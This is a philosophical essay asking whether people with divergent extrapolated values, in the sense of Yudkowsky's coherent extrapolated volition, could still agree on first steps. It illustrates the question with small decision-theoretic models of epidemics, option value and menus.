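# Whether people whose long-run values diverge can agree on what to do now

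## The question and how to state it precisely

A person's extrapolated values are the values that person would hold after learning more, reasoning better and becoming more the person they wish to be. Philosophers have long used versions of this idea to say what is good for someone, or what is right. Nobody knows whether different people's extrapolated values would turn out alike. With enough knowledge and reflection, people who now disagree about religion, equality or the worth of tradition might end up wanting the same world, or they might end up further apart than they started. A narrower question is whether people could still agree about what to do now even if their values diverge in the long run. Neighbours of different faiths will fight a house fire together, but they may not agree to build the same school, because a school shapes what the next generation wants.

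The question took its present form in 2004, when Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* what goal builders should give an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He proposed that the AI should act on whatever humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on, so the proposal depends heavily on how much those wishes agree, and on what.

### Fred and the two boxes

The proposal starts with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses A and asks for it, but the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky argues that giving Fred box A does not help him, even though he asked for it. Fred chose A only because he thought it held the diamond, and he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls Fred's actual request his decision, and what he would have chosen with better information his volition. Extrapolating Fred's volition means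 working it out from knowledge of both Fred and the boxes.

Harder requests need much more extrapolation. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer, and the question is what code he would want in a superhuman AI. To answer it, he would need years of education and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. His education could go several ways, and each would probably lead him to write a different AI. But today's Fred would not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never heard of either, and he would still not want it however his education went.

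Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in what he admits are poetic terms, as what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It counts only where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes reinforce one another, and it follows our own wishes about how to extrapolate and interpret us. Knowing more covers someone who chooses box A because he doesn't know that the diamond he wants is in box B. Thinking faster covers someone who would use ropes and sticks in an elaborate way to reach a banana but, with another week's thought, would see and prefer a simple way. Being more the people we wished we were covers conflict within a person. Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he actually hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less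 hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. Growing up further together accounts for other people's influence, since nobody forms values alone.

Yudkowsky also offers rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation (he calls them ad hoc).

- Spread is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, his volition about bananas has spread.
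- Muddle is self-contradiction. Give Fred the banana and he does not want it; withhold it and he complains.
- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the volition to Fred as he is now, together with the shakiness of the steps that led to it. At short distance Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance he would need long education and argument, after which the answer would look obvious. At long distance he would find it blankly incomprehensible.

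Distance matters partly because it determines who can check the result. A friend who extrapolates Fred's wishes a short way can ask him whether the guess is right. Yudkowsky thinks people should extrapolate one another's wishes no further than that, because their guesses about others are unreliable and they have a strong urge to interfere for someone's own good.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

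Extrapolation resembles an older idea in moral philosophy. David Hume and Adam Smith held versions of the ideal-observer theory, which ties moral judgement to the reactions of a suitably perfect spectator, and Roderick Firth gave it a modern form in 1952. According to a summary from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. CEV begins with each actual person rather than an impartial stranger, which puts it closer to the later ideal-adviser theories.

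In a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), Peter Railton describes a case very like Fred's. Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, history and surroundings and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, if he were to find himself in Lonnie's place. Railton does not assume that such advisers would recommend the same ends to everyone. He expects more consensus where people are most alike, for instance in their basic motives, and where they learn well by trial and error, though he says he is in no position to say whether these predictions are correct.

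In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that people have genuine reasons for action only if all fully rational beings would converge in their desires, and he saw reason for some confidence that they would. Sobel replied in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) that neither claim was adequately justified. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says his attempt to vindicate the second claim failed, and he now bases his case for moral reasons on the nature of agency instead.

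Another of Smith's distinctions still holds despite that retreat, and it bears directly on present action. Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, separates following the advice of one's idealised self from following its example, and rejects the second as implausible. A healthy Lonnie-Plus might pour himself the milk, but Lonnie needs Lonnie-Plus's view of what a dehydrated man should drink. Similarly, idealised advisers could agree about the predicament of the people they advise while wanting quite different lives for themselves.

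### Emergency first aid

Yudkowsky arrives at the possibility of limited agreement through a technical worry that a machine may be unable to model people accurately without the model itself becoming a person. Avoiding such models may limit how well the machine can predict individuals, he argues, but a whole population may be easier to predict than any one member. A rough extrapolation might give 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to some proposition. He suggests that such predictions might suffice for "emergency first aid", and guesses that the more obvious the need, the more likely people's volitions at medium distance are to converge.

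He returns to the phrase later in the text and guesses that people would want CEV to look for good-enough measures that help civilisation through an emergency, and to leave humanity to do its own work and decide its own future. The extrapolation would then need only enough detail to find measures on which people's possible volitions mostly agree. Where the course of humanity is not yet predictable, he advises leaving options open and waiting for people to decide.

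The word "coherent" in the name refers to this restriction. GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki page, quotes Yudkowsky explaining that the AI should act only on the parts of extrapolated volitions that are coherent, and that he never meant the word as a forecast that they will be. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry that restates the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips while disagreeing about the best pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone.

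Yudkowsky labels these claims as guesses. He does not list the first-aid measures or argue for the link between obvious need and convergence, and he concedes that enough spread could prevent even first aid. "Volitions converge" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people come to share values, or that people with different values come to favour the same measure. The second claim is weaker and could be true even if the first is false. Distinguishing them requires some notation.

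### The claim in symbols

Let a history $h$ be a complete course of events from now on: the lasting state in which the world settles, and everything that happens on the way there. Person $i$'s extrapolated values are a function $V_i$ that gives each history a number, with a higher number for a history that is better by $i$'s extrapolated lights. Let $\pi$ stand for how later choices will go, meaning who will make them and by what rule. The value to person $i$ of taking action $a$ now is then

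$$Q_i(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a, \pi)\, V_i(h).$$

In words: take action $a$, let whoever holds power under $\pi$ make the later choices, and average $V_i$ over the histories that could follow, weighting each by its probability. The probability $P$ has no subscript because extrapolated people know the same facts. (Agreement that exists only because people hold contradictory beliefs about the results is a separate and less reliable thing.)

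The value a person places on a first step depends on $\pi$. A strong police force has one value to a person whose allies will command it and another to a person whose enemies will, even if the two care about exactly the same things. Asking each person which first step they would take if they could control everything afterwards will tend to overstate agreement, because it uses a different $\pi$ for each person and they cannot all be in control.

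The formula also assumes that $V_i$ exists, but a muddled person may not have one. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No assignment of numbers fits those preferences. That person still definitely prefers pizza without poison, so one action can be clearly better for someone whose other preferences are circular. Spread is less of an obstacle because it leaves several candidate functions for $V_i$, and one can average over those as well. The formula does not include distance, so $Q_i$ could be correct even if $i$ cannot see why today.

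People agree on ends when the same lasting state is best by everyone's values. Agreement on action is about the $Q_i$ and comes in three grades. The default, $d$, is what happens if people make no joint decision.

- A common best action is an action $a^*$ with $Q_i(a^*) \geq Q_i(a)$ for every person $i$ and every available action $a$.
- A common improvement is an action $a$ with $Q_i(a) > Q_i(d)$ for every $i$. It may be nobody's favourite.
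- A common objection is an objection to an action $b$ for which some single alternative $c$ has $Q_i(c) > Q_i(b)$ for every $i$. Everyone would be glad to rule out $b$, so long as $c$ stays available.

If everyone strictly prefers a common best action to the default, that action is also a common improvement. If a common improvement exists, so does a common objection to the default. Neither implication holds in reverse. None of the definitions requires comparing one person's numbers with another's, so nobody has to decide whether 60 means as much for one person as for another.

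Arbital's simplest example of helping a group fits these definitions well. Two people ask for juice, and the helper can carry only one kind. The helper should find a kind that both would like (a common improvement on going thirsty) and that isn't poisoned (a common objection). If no kind pleases both, Arbital suggests one that the first person likes and the second feels lukewarm about. The two then don't agree on a juice, so a coin flip or similar procedure decides whose preference wins.

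People who agree on ends can still disagree about what to do. Two people can want the same lasting world but disagree about how many deaths to accept on the way to it, which is why $V_i$ covers whole histories. The opposite case, where people agree about what to do but not on ends, is the one that matters for people whose values diverge.

### Two groups and an epidemic

Suppose two groups share a country where an epidemic breaks out. Each wants to change the country permanently, the Agrarians into small farming villages and the Urbanists into a few dense cities. It cannot become both, so their long-run goals conflict.

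Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the epidemic is stopped, each group assigns 100 to a history that leads to its own society and 20 to one that leads to the other group's. If the epidemic runs its course, both values fall by 20. Suppose also that each group has an even chance of settling the country's future later, whatever they do about the epidemic. A joint campaign to stop it is then worth $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 20 = 60$ to each group, and doing nothing is worth 40.

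| Choice | Value to Agrarians | Value to Urbanists |
|---|---|---|
| Now: joint campaign against the epidemic | 60 | 60 |
| Now: no campaign (the default) | 40 | 40 |
| Later, epidemic stopped: villages | 100 | 20 |
| Later, epidemic stopped: cities | 20 | 100 |

The joint campaign is a common best action, even though the two groups want opposite things in the later choice. Neither group has to compromise its long-run values to support the campaign.

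A wider choice of actions weakens the agreement, even when nobody's values change. Suppose either group's own health agency could run the campaign instead, and the prestige of doing so would raise that group's later chance to 0.7. A campaign under the Agrarian agency is worth 76 to the Agrarians and 44 to the Urbanists; under the Urbanist agency the figures swap. Each group now prefers its own agency, so no action is best for both. All three campaigns remain common improvements, and both groups still object to doing nothing. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, makes a related point about resources: two people who each want an apple have no quarrel if there are two apples, but may well have one if there is only one.

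Suppose the choice is again between the original two actions, but the only workable campaign gives an Urbanist ministry emergency powers that it will keep, which lowers the Agrarians' later chance after a campaign from 0.5 to 0.2. The Agrarians think the epidemic is as bad as they did before, but the campaign is now worth $0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 20 = 36$ to them, less than the 40 they expect from doing nothing. For the Urbanists, its value rises to 84. Each group now prefers a different action, so there is no common improvement and no common objection.

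The breaking point has a simple form. Let $c$ be the harm that a campaign prevents, by a group's own values, let $g$ be the gap between that group's favoured society and its rival's, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the campaign lowers the group's chance of getting its way later. The group supports the campaign as long as

$$c > \Delta \times g.$$

With $c = 20$ and $g = 80$, either group will tolerate a drop in its chance from 0.5 to as low as 0.25. Yudkowsky's guess about obvious need concerns the left side of this inequality. A worse epidemic raises $c$, so each group will tolerate a larger loss. The right side depends on how far the remedy shifts later power and how much the outcome matters to each group, and it can be large enough to prevent agreement even when everyone can see how bad the epidemic is.

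## Why extrapolated values may diverge

The size of $g$, the gap between a group's favoured society and its rival's, depends on how far people's extrapolated values differ. If more knowledge and reflection led the Agrarians and the Urbanists to want the same society, $g$ would be zero, and neither group would mind which of them gained power from the campaign. Some philosophers have argued that people in general would end up wanting nearly the same society.

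### The case for convergence

Michael Smith made the strongest claim, that all fully rational beings would converge in their desires, though he no longer thinks he showed it. Derek Parfit defended a more modest claim in *On What Matters* (2011), that people would have similar beliefs about what matters and what they have reason to do if they all knew the relevant nonmoral facts, used the same concepts, had thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He accepted that if people would still disagree deeply under those conditions, it would be hard to believe that human beings can recognise truths about these matters.

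Parfit's claim is about beliefs, whereas extrapolated values are about what people would want. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that what people believe is right can differ from what they want, even if there are objective moral truths. If believing that something is wrong does not by itself motivate anyone, a whole society could learn the truth and behave as before. If it does motivate people, they may avoid learning truths that would lead them to give something up (the essay suggests this may be why people dislike lectures about giving to charity). Moorhouse and MacAskill still think convergence is more likely if such truths exist than if they don't.

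A less abstract argument starts from the causes of present disagreement. Two people may disagree about whether to legalise euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences, and extrapolation would give them both the same facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that much apparent moral disagreement is like this, but they don't estimate how much, and errors of fact are the easiest for extrapolation to resolve. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, lists eight people whose present values seem open to correction. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings, and he would stop caring if he knew. Denny already knows that $10,000 given to a malaria charity would save several lives, but he is still inclined to buy a grand piano instead. He might choose differently if he imagined those lives more vividly. Harriet wants a colleague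 to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Carlsmith thinks Alfred's is basically the only one of the eight cases that comes down to a plain mistake about what his actions achieve. Most of the others require someone to judge which of a person's conflicting attitudes should take priority, and two people could judge that differently.

People also share much of their psychology. Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary argument for this in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), drawing on John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Complex mental machinery needs many genes that work together. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so a gene that depends on others can spread only once the others are common. All humans should therefore have the same basic emotional equipment and differ mainly in the details. This is a good reason to expect human extrapolations to be closer to one another than to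 a spider's, but it doesn't show that they would coincide. The same equipment can produce different results from different upbringings, as the human capacity for language produces thousands of languages.

Prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the position of women have moved in the same direction across much of the world, which seems encouraging, but Moorhouse and MacAskill offer several explanations under which that movement would not continue. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. They may suit a post-industrial economy and lose their advantage in a different one. Or countries may have adopted similar values because conformity makes trade easier and war less likely. Outside pressure can change sincere beliefs. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the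 church's president reported a revelation forbidding the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement that comes from such pressure might not survive if people reflected without it.

### What reflection leaves open

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk 10 metres will still be close together whichever way each goes, but if they walk 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People have so far done very little moral reflection, so the similarity of their values now is weak evidence about how similar their values would be after much more.

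The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. Reflection might instead draw people towards the same values, in which case more reflection would bring them closer together. So although the comparison removes one reason to expect convergence, it doesn't show why we should expect divergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill base that expectation on what they call free parameters, which are questions that facts and consistency seem unable to settle if there is no objective moral truth.

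Two people who both become classical utilitarians would agree that the best world is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which sizes and types of brain (or other physical structure) produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are far too weak to settle these questions. They compare reaching the same answers to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. People who aren't utilitarians have even more to settle, such as which other goods matter, how to trade them off, and exactly how quickly each good loses value as it accumulates.

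The idealising procedure itself leaves choices open. One person might keep a strong intuition even if it makes their theory messy, while another gives up the intuition for a simpler theory. People can also differ about which arguments should persuade them, whether they need to be consistent at all, and how far from their present values they are willing to end up. CEV follows people's own wishes about how their values should be extrapolated, so it could preserve these differences. Someone who wanted to reflect only within the bounds of a religion might end up with very different extrapolated values from someone who wanted to question everything.

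Even one person's values may not extrapolate to a single result. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light ricocheting between tiny mirror-like machines. This being can't explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, except to say that it is a bit like happiness. It may have discovered something precious, or it may have gone wrong. A more ordinary case is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may consider it brainwashing, but will find it illuminating after reading it. Carlsmith considers deciding which experiences belong in the extrapolation procedure by the person's actual attitudes, by their idealised attitudes, or independently of their attitudes, and he finds problems with all three. If people simply have to choose,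 two people who start out much alike may choose differently.

Sobel raised another difficulty in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). An idealised self would seem to need to know two lives from the inside to compare them properly. But some lives are the way they are partly because of what the person living them doesn't know. An adviser who has lived in dozens of different ways can't also have the outlook of an Amish woman who has known only one. Sobel doubted that erasing the adviser's memories before each life and restoring them at the end would produce one reliable viewpoint for ranking them all. If he is right, more information can't guarantee a single answer even for one person.

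Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that all value depends on the attitudes of valuers, argues that the values people start from are accidents. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she points out that if humans had evolved more as lions did, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's offspring. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argues that people could have bizarre values without making any mistake of fact or logic. One of her examples is a Caligula whose deepest aim is to make others suffer. He can reflect only from the values he already has, so reflection gives him no reason to stop. If such a person is possible, Smith's original claim about all rational beings is false. The case is weaker evidence about actual people, who share an evolutionary history and start with values much more alike than those of Caligula and his victims.

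### Small differences under strong optimisation

Even if people's extrapolated values differed only a little, that might be alarming, as Carlsmith (2024) explores in *An even deeper atheism*. Many people who worry about AI argue that a powerful enough machine with slightly wrong values would produce a world with almost nothing of value in it. If they are right, a powerful enough human should likewise produce a world with almost nothing of value in it, as judged by another human's slightly different values. This would not follow if humans converged closely enough on reflection, but Carlsmith describes that as a strong and convenient hypothesis that still lacks a defence.

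Strong optimisation could make small differences in values grow, though a simple statistical model shows that it doesn't always do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, for example, that a life optimised for pleasure might approach undifferentiated bliss, with few preferences left to satisfy. Someone who values satisfied preferences would see little value in such a life.

Suppose Ann and Ben each give every available option a score. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is $\rho = 0.9$. Ann picks her favourite from $n$ options. Let $m_n$ be the expected score of the best of $n$, which is about 2.5 for a hundred options and 4.9 for a million. If Ann gives an option the score $x$, Ben's expected score for it is $\rho x$. His expected score for Ann's favourite is therefore $\rho\, m_n$, while his own favourite would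 have given him $m_n$ on average. His expected shortfall is

$$(1 - \rho)\, m_n.$$

| Number of options | Ben's score for his own favourite | Ben's score for Ann's favourite | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.25 (10%) |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 (10%) |

Going from a hundred options to a million roughly doubles Ben's loss, but the loss stays at 10% of what he could have had. With two options, Ann and Ben pick the same one about 86% of the time, and that chance falls towards zero as the number of options grows. Ben loses little in this model when they disagree about the very best option, because Ann's favourite is also excellent by his values. He would much rather let Ann choose from a million options than choose for himself from a hundred.

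A catastrophic loss for Ben therefore needs a further premise, which heavy tails could provide. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. In one example, each score is the sum of a part that Ann and Ben share and a part private to each of them. The shared part is normal with variance 0.9, and the private parts follow a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom) scaled to variance 0.1. The correlation is still 0.9, and with a hundred options Ben's loss is still modest. With a million, Ann's favourite typically scores about 21 for her, almost all of it from her private part, while Ben's expected score for it is only about 0.2. His own favourite would typically have scored about 21 for him, so he loses around 99% of its value.

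Heavy tails in the shared part have the opposite effect. The best options then stand out for reasons that Ann and Ben both care about, and Ben's proportional loss shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows. A high correlation across ordinary choices is compatible with either result. How much Ben would lose in Ann's ideal world depends on whether the most valuable things are ones they both value.

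### Whether the best futures are a narrow target

In Forethought's companion essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve even half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. This premise, if true, would make the loss catastrophic. They count extinction as zero and use gambles to compare the value of futures. A future is worth less than half as much as the best one if an even chance of the best future or extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

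In their simplest model, a future's value is the product of several factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy and free clones could therefore be far less valuable than the best futures because it lacks diversity. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average product is $2^{-5}$, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, which is about 7% of the 0.48 scored by a future better than 99.9% of them.

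The model's low scores come partly from assuming that the five factors are independent. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe them as relatively independent. If one cause, such as the wisdom of the people in charge, moved all five up and down together, the average product would be about 0.17, and a future better than three quarters of the others would score 0.24.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that, on some moral views, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. A splendid civilisation confined to the Milky Way would then achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Even using them all would not be enough if the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is probably true. They note that wealth and scientific citations have heavy-tailed distributions.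 They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but both are weak evidence for a claim about minds that nobody has yet built.

A person might instead think that value has a ceiling and that a modest utopia already comes close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most such views are still "fussy", their word for views on which few futures come near the best. If a view puts goods and bads on separate scales, each with its own ceiling, devoting one part in $10^{22}$ of the reachable universe to bad things could lose half the achievable value. Views that cap the difference humanity makes, and subtract bads from goods before applying the cap, can be "easygoing" rather than fussy. But Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible, partly because a tiny shift in the balance of good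 and bad could move a future from no better than extinction to nearly ideal.

Small disagreements matter more when people's values are fussy, meaning that they consider only a narrow range of futures close to ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the disagreements that remain after reflection would then probably be enough to make one person's ideal future lose most of its value for another. An easygoing person would lose much less, so the argument depends on most people's extrapolated values being fussy.

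Some of the disputes are about how to measure the value of a future. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the argument, compares a guaranteed world of abundance, freedom and peace with a gamble that offers a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. It concedes that intuition strongly favours the guaranteed world, but argues that this intuition is mistaken. That may be a fair answer if the question is what is really best. But extrapolated values are whatever people would want after reflecting, and someone who heard every argument and still refused the gamble would have easygoing values. *No Easy Eutopia* gives little reason to think that reflection makes people more easygoing, but many people may be fairly easygoing to begin with.

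A critic objects in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* that the multiplied factors can never fall below zero, although some futures would be worse than nothing, such as one that spread suffering wildlife across the universe. Allowing for negative values would raise the stakes, because one person's ideal world could be actively bad by another's values. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse warned against the opposite error, which is to treat a low fraction as a bleak future. A world could have a tiny fraction of the best possible value and still be far better than the present one. Someone else's utopia could therefore be far from a person's favourite outcome and still be better than the default.

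MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and compromise, then settled on 5–10% after studying them further.

### Whether a tyrant's extrapolated values would be benign

One debate applied these questions to an extreme case. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that a future shaped by Putin's extrapolated values would probably go well. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals whatever he wants, so much of his cruelty would lose its purpose once his power was secure. Rulers also have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty that most humans share. Habryka's best guess is that the vast majority of people, including most of those we call bad,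 would want a world full of flourishing beings. A ruler who merely hated his existing enemies might torture them, which would be terrible, but the harm would outweigh the good on a cosmic scale only if he also wanted to create new victims.

Habryka accepts that human values may diverge radically on reflection, and he would prefer a future based on his own. But he compares a future based on someone else's values, such as Putin's, with an empty universe or one shaped by the values of an animal or a current AI system. In terms of the statistical model, he is betting that other people would still give Putin's favourite world a high score.

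Commenters replied that some people enjoy domination for its own sake. A religious zealot might start by wanting sinners in hell because God wills it, come to see their punishment as part of any just world, and go on wanting it after losing his faith. A selfish ruler might save the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court at his mercy, rather than fill the universe with other people. There might then be as much terror as flourishing. One commenter thought Putin controlling a human-level AI would be worse than extinction. Habryka answered that few people would knowingly keep false beliefs, and that a taste for terrorising others probably wouldn't grow with the resources available. He put his confidence about Putin at over 90%.

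One commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy once they are free from pressure, and that the risk is nearer 10% for those who gain great power. Another doubted that each person's values can end up in only one place. Someone who dislikes beer can learn to enjoy it and be glad, or never learn and miss nothing, and the commenter suggested that people might acquire kindness or cruelty in the same way. A third thought that tastes which deliver nothing of real value tend to fade with experience. These are guesses from general impressions of human nature, and none of the commenters could observe anyone's extrapolated values.

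The arguments make divergence plausible but don't show how large it would be. People who now agree about almost every choice they face might lose a tenth of what they care about in one another's ideal worlds, or nearly all of it, and we can't tell which from their present agreement.

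## How different ends can recommend the same first step

A choice made today settles only part of the future, so people whose extrapolated values are far apart may still prefer the same option. A girl who hopes to be a surgeon and a boy who hopes to be a poet both need to learn to read. In the notation used earlier, people's $V_i$ can rank complete histories very differently while their $Q_i$, the value of a first step, is highest for the same step. That step might provide something useful for every end, or keep open a decision that people aren't ready to make. Their ends might also be so distant that every way of reaching them starts with the same step.

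### Goods that serve many ends

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls called the things a rational person would want more of, whatever else they wanted, "primary goods". His list includes rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect. Rawls needed the list for a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it or what they will want from life. They can still judge a society by the primary goods they would get.

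People who don't know their own extrapolated values are in a similar position. Nobody can say what they would want after a thousand years of reflection, but most people can expect being alive, healthy and able to think clearly to help them get it.

Primary goods are less neutral than they look. A monk may want to be poor, but Rawls answered that nobody has to accept a larger share than they want. Adina Schwartz objected in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973) that some people might think it harmful to live in a very wealthy society. An Agrarian who turns down a pay rise still can't stop other people from building cities as the whole country gets richer. Rawls later based the list of primary goods on what citizens need to be free and equal, which makes it part of a moral outlook and weakens it as a prediction about what everyone would want whatever their ends.

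A good can also be useful for every end without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of robbing a bank, where he has plenty of uses for the money but also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Both philosophers are criticising the argument that almost any advanced AI would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Their distinction also applies to a town considering whether to build a hospital. Everyone may want better health, but some may vote against the hospital because it would stand on a burial ground. $Q_i$ is the value of the whole action, including whatever a person dislikes about the way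 it provides the good.

Agreement about instrumental goods may also run out. In their Forethought essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people with very different worldviews agree about the value of health, wealth and autonomy. For example, people who think a good life consists of pleasant experiences and people who think it consists of getting what one wants agree that health is usually good for a person, though neither group thinks it good in itself. Once everyone is as healthy as they can be, further improvements have to aim at pleasure or at satisfied wants, and the two groups will favour different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two moral views whose lists of priorities both start with easily curable diseases, followed by extreme poverty. The lists might match for a long way before they diverge, at a point where a near-best future on one view rules out a near-best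 future on the other.

A small model shows how this can happen without any change in values. Clara and Dev sit on a town council. Clara ultimately cares about chapels and Dev about theatres, and both care about health. If the town spends $h$ on health, $c$ on chapels and $k$ on theatres, Clara values the result at $20 \ln h + c$ and Dev values it at $20 \ln h + k$. The next unit of health spending is worth $20/h$ to both of them, while the next unit for their own favourite project is always worth 1. Both would therefore spend the first 20 units on health, after which Clara would spend the rest on chapels and Dev would spend it on theatres.

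| Budget | Both would spend on health | Left to argue about | Share they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 2% |

As the town gets richer, the councillors agree about a smaller share of its budget. But they agree about the first 20 units in every row, so they still agree about what to do first. They lose that agreement only if the town has already paid for health, or if the council has to vote on a complete budget at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the fork could be very far from the world today. Their argument gives people no reason to stop curing diseases, though it is a good reason not to infer shared values from present agreement about curing them.

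### Keeping a decision open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop a wild area whose value will become clearer later. They found that a planner who replaces the uncertain future value with its average tends to develop too readily.

For example, a dam would produce electricity worth 10 over the next ten years and 60 after that. It would flood a valley whose plants may turn out to be worth 100 or nothing, with equal chances, and botanists will know which in ten years. Building now is worth 70. Preserving the valley for good is worth 50 on average, so building looks better. But the town could also wait, and then preserve the valley if the plants are valuable and build the dam if they aren't. Waiting is worth $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 60 = 80$, which is more than either final decision.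 If $v$ is the unknown value of the valley, the general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v, 60)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[v],\, 60).$$

A person who decides after learning $v$ does at least as well on average as one who must decide beforehand. The difference between their average results is the option value, which here is $80 - 60 = 20$. Waiting is right because this exceeds the 10 in early electricity that the town loses by waiting.

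People can also be uncertain about their own values. Suppose the facts about the valley are clear, but Clara and Dev don't know how much they will care about wild places after ten more years of thought. Clara thinks there is a 90% chance that she will value the valley at 100, and Dev thinks there is a 30% chance that he will. Otherwise they will value it at nothing. If they had to decide for good today, Clara would preserve the valley (90 against 70) and Dev would build the dam (70 against 30). If they can wait, and each expects to be the one who decides later, waiting is worth 96 to Clara and 72 to Dev. Both therefore prefer waiting to making either final decision today, even though they lean in opposite directions.

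Their agreement depends on their being unsure of their own values. Dev will want to build at once if he thinks his chance of coming to value the valley is below 25%. Someone certain of their values gains nothing by waiting to find out what they are, so option value will do little to reconcile two people who have finished reflecting and reached opposite conclusions. The role of uncertainty here fits Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open where humanity's course isn't yet predictable, since a wider spread of possible outcomes usually makes open options more valuable.

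Waiting also has to leave both options available. Doing nothing during an epidemic lets people die, and an appeal to caution doesn't settle the choice when acting and waiting both cause irreversible losses.

### Larger menus

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave the preference for open options a more general form. He considered a person who first chooses a set of things, which economists call a menu, and later picks one thing from it. The person has a preference for flexibility if every menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. A menu of fish and steak can then be strictly better than a menu of fish alone and also strictly better than a menu of steak alone. That would make no sense for someone who already knew which dish they would want. In a formula that the economist Sadowski sets out, with slightly different symbols here,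 the value of a menu $A$ is

$$W(A) = \sum_s \mu(s) \max_{x \in A} u_s(x).$$

Each $s$ is a set of tastes that the person might have later, $\mu(s)$ is the weight they give to having those tastes, and $u_s(x)$ is how much they would then like item $x$. Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or another dish, and values the dish they turn out to want at 10 and the other at 4. A menu with only fish is worth 7, and a menu with both is worth 10.

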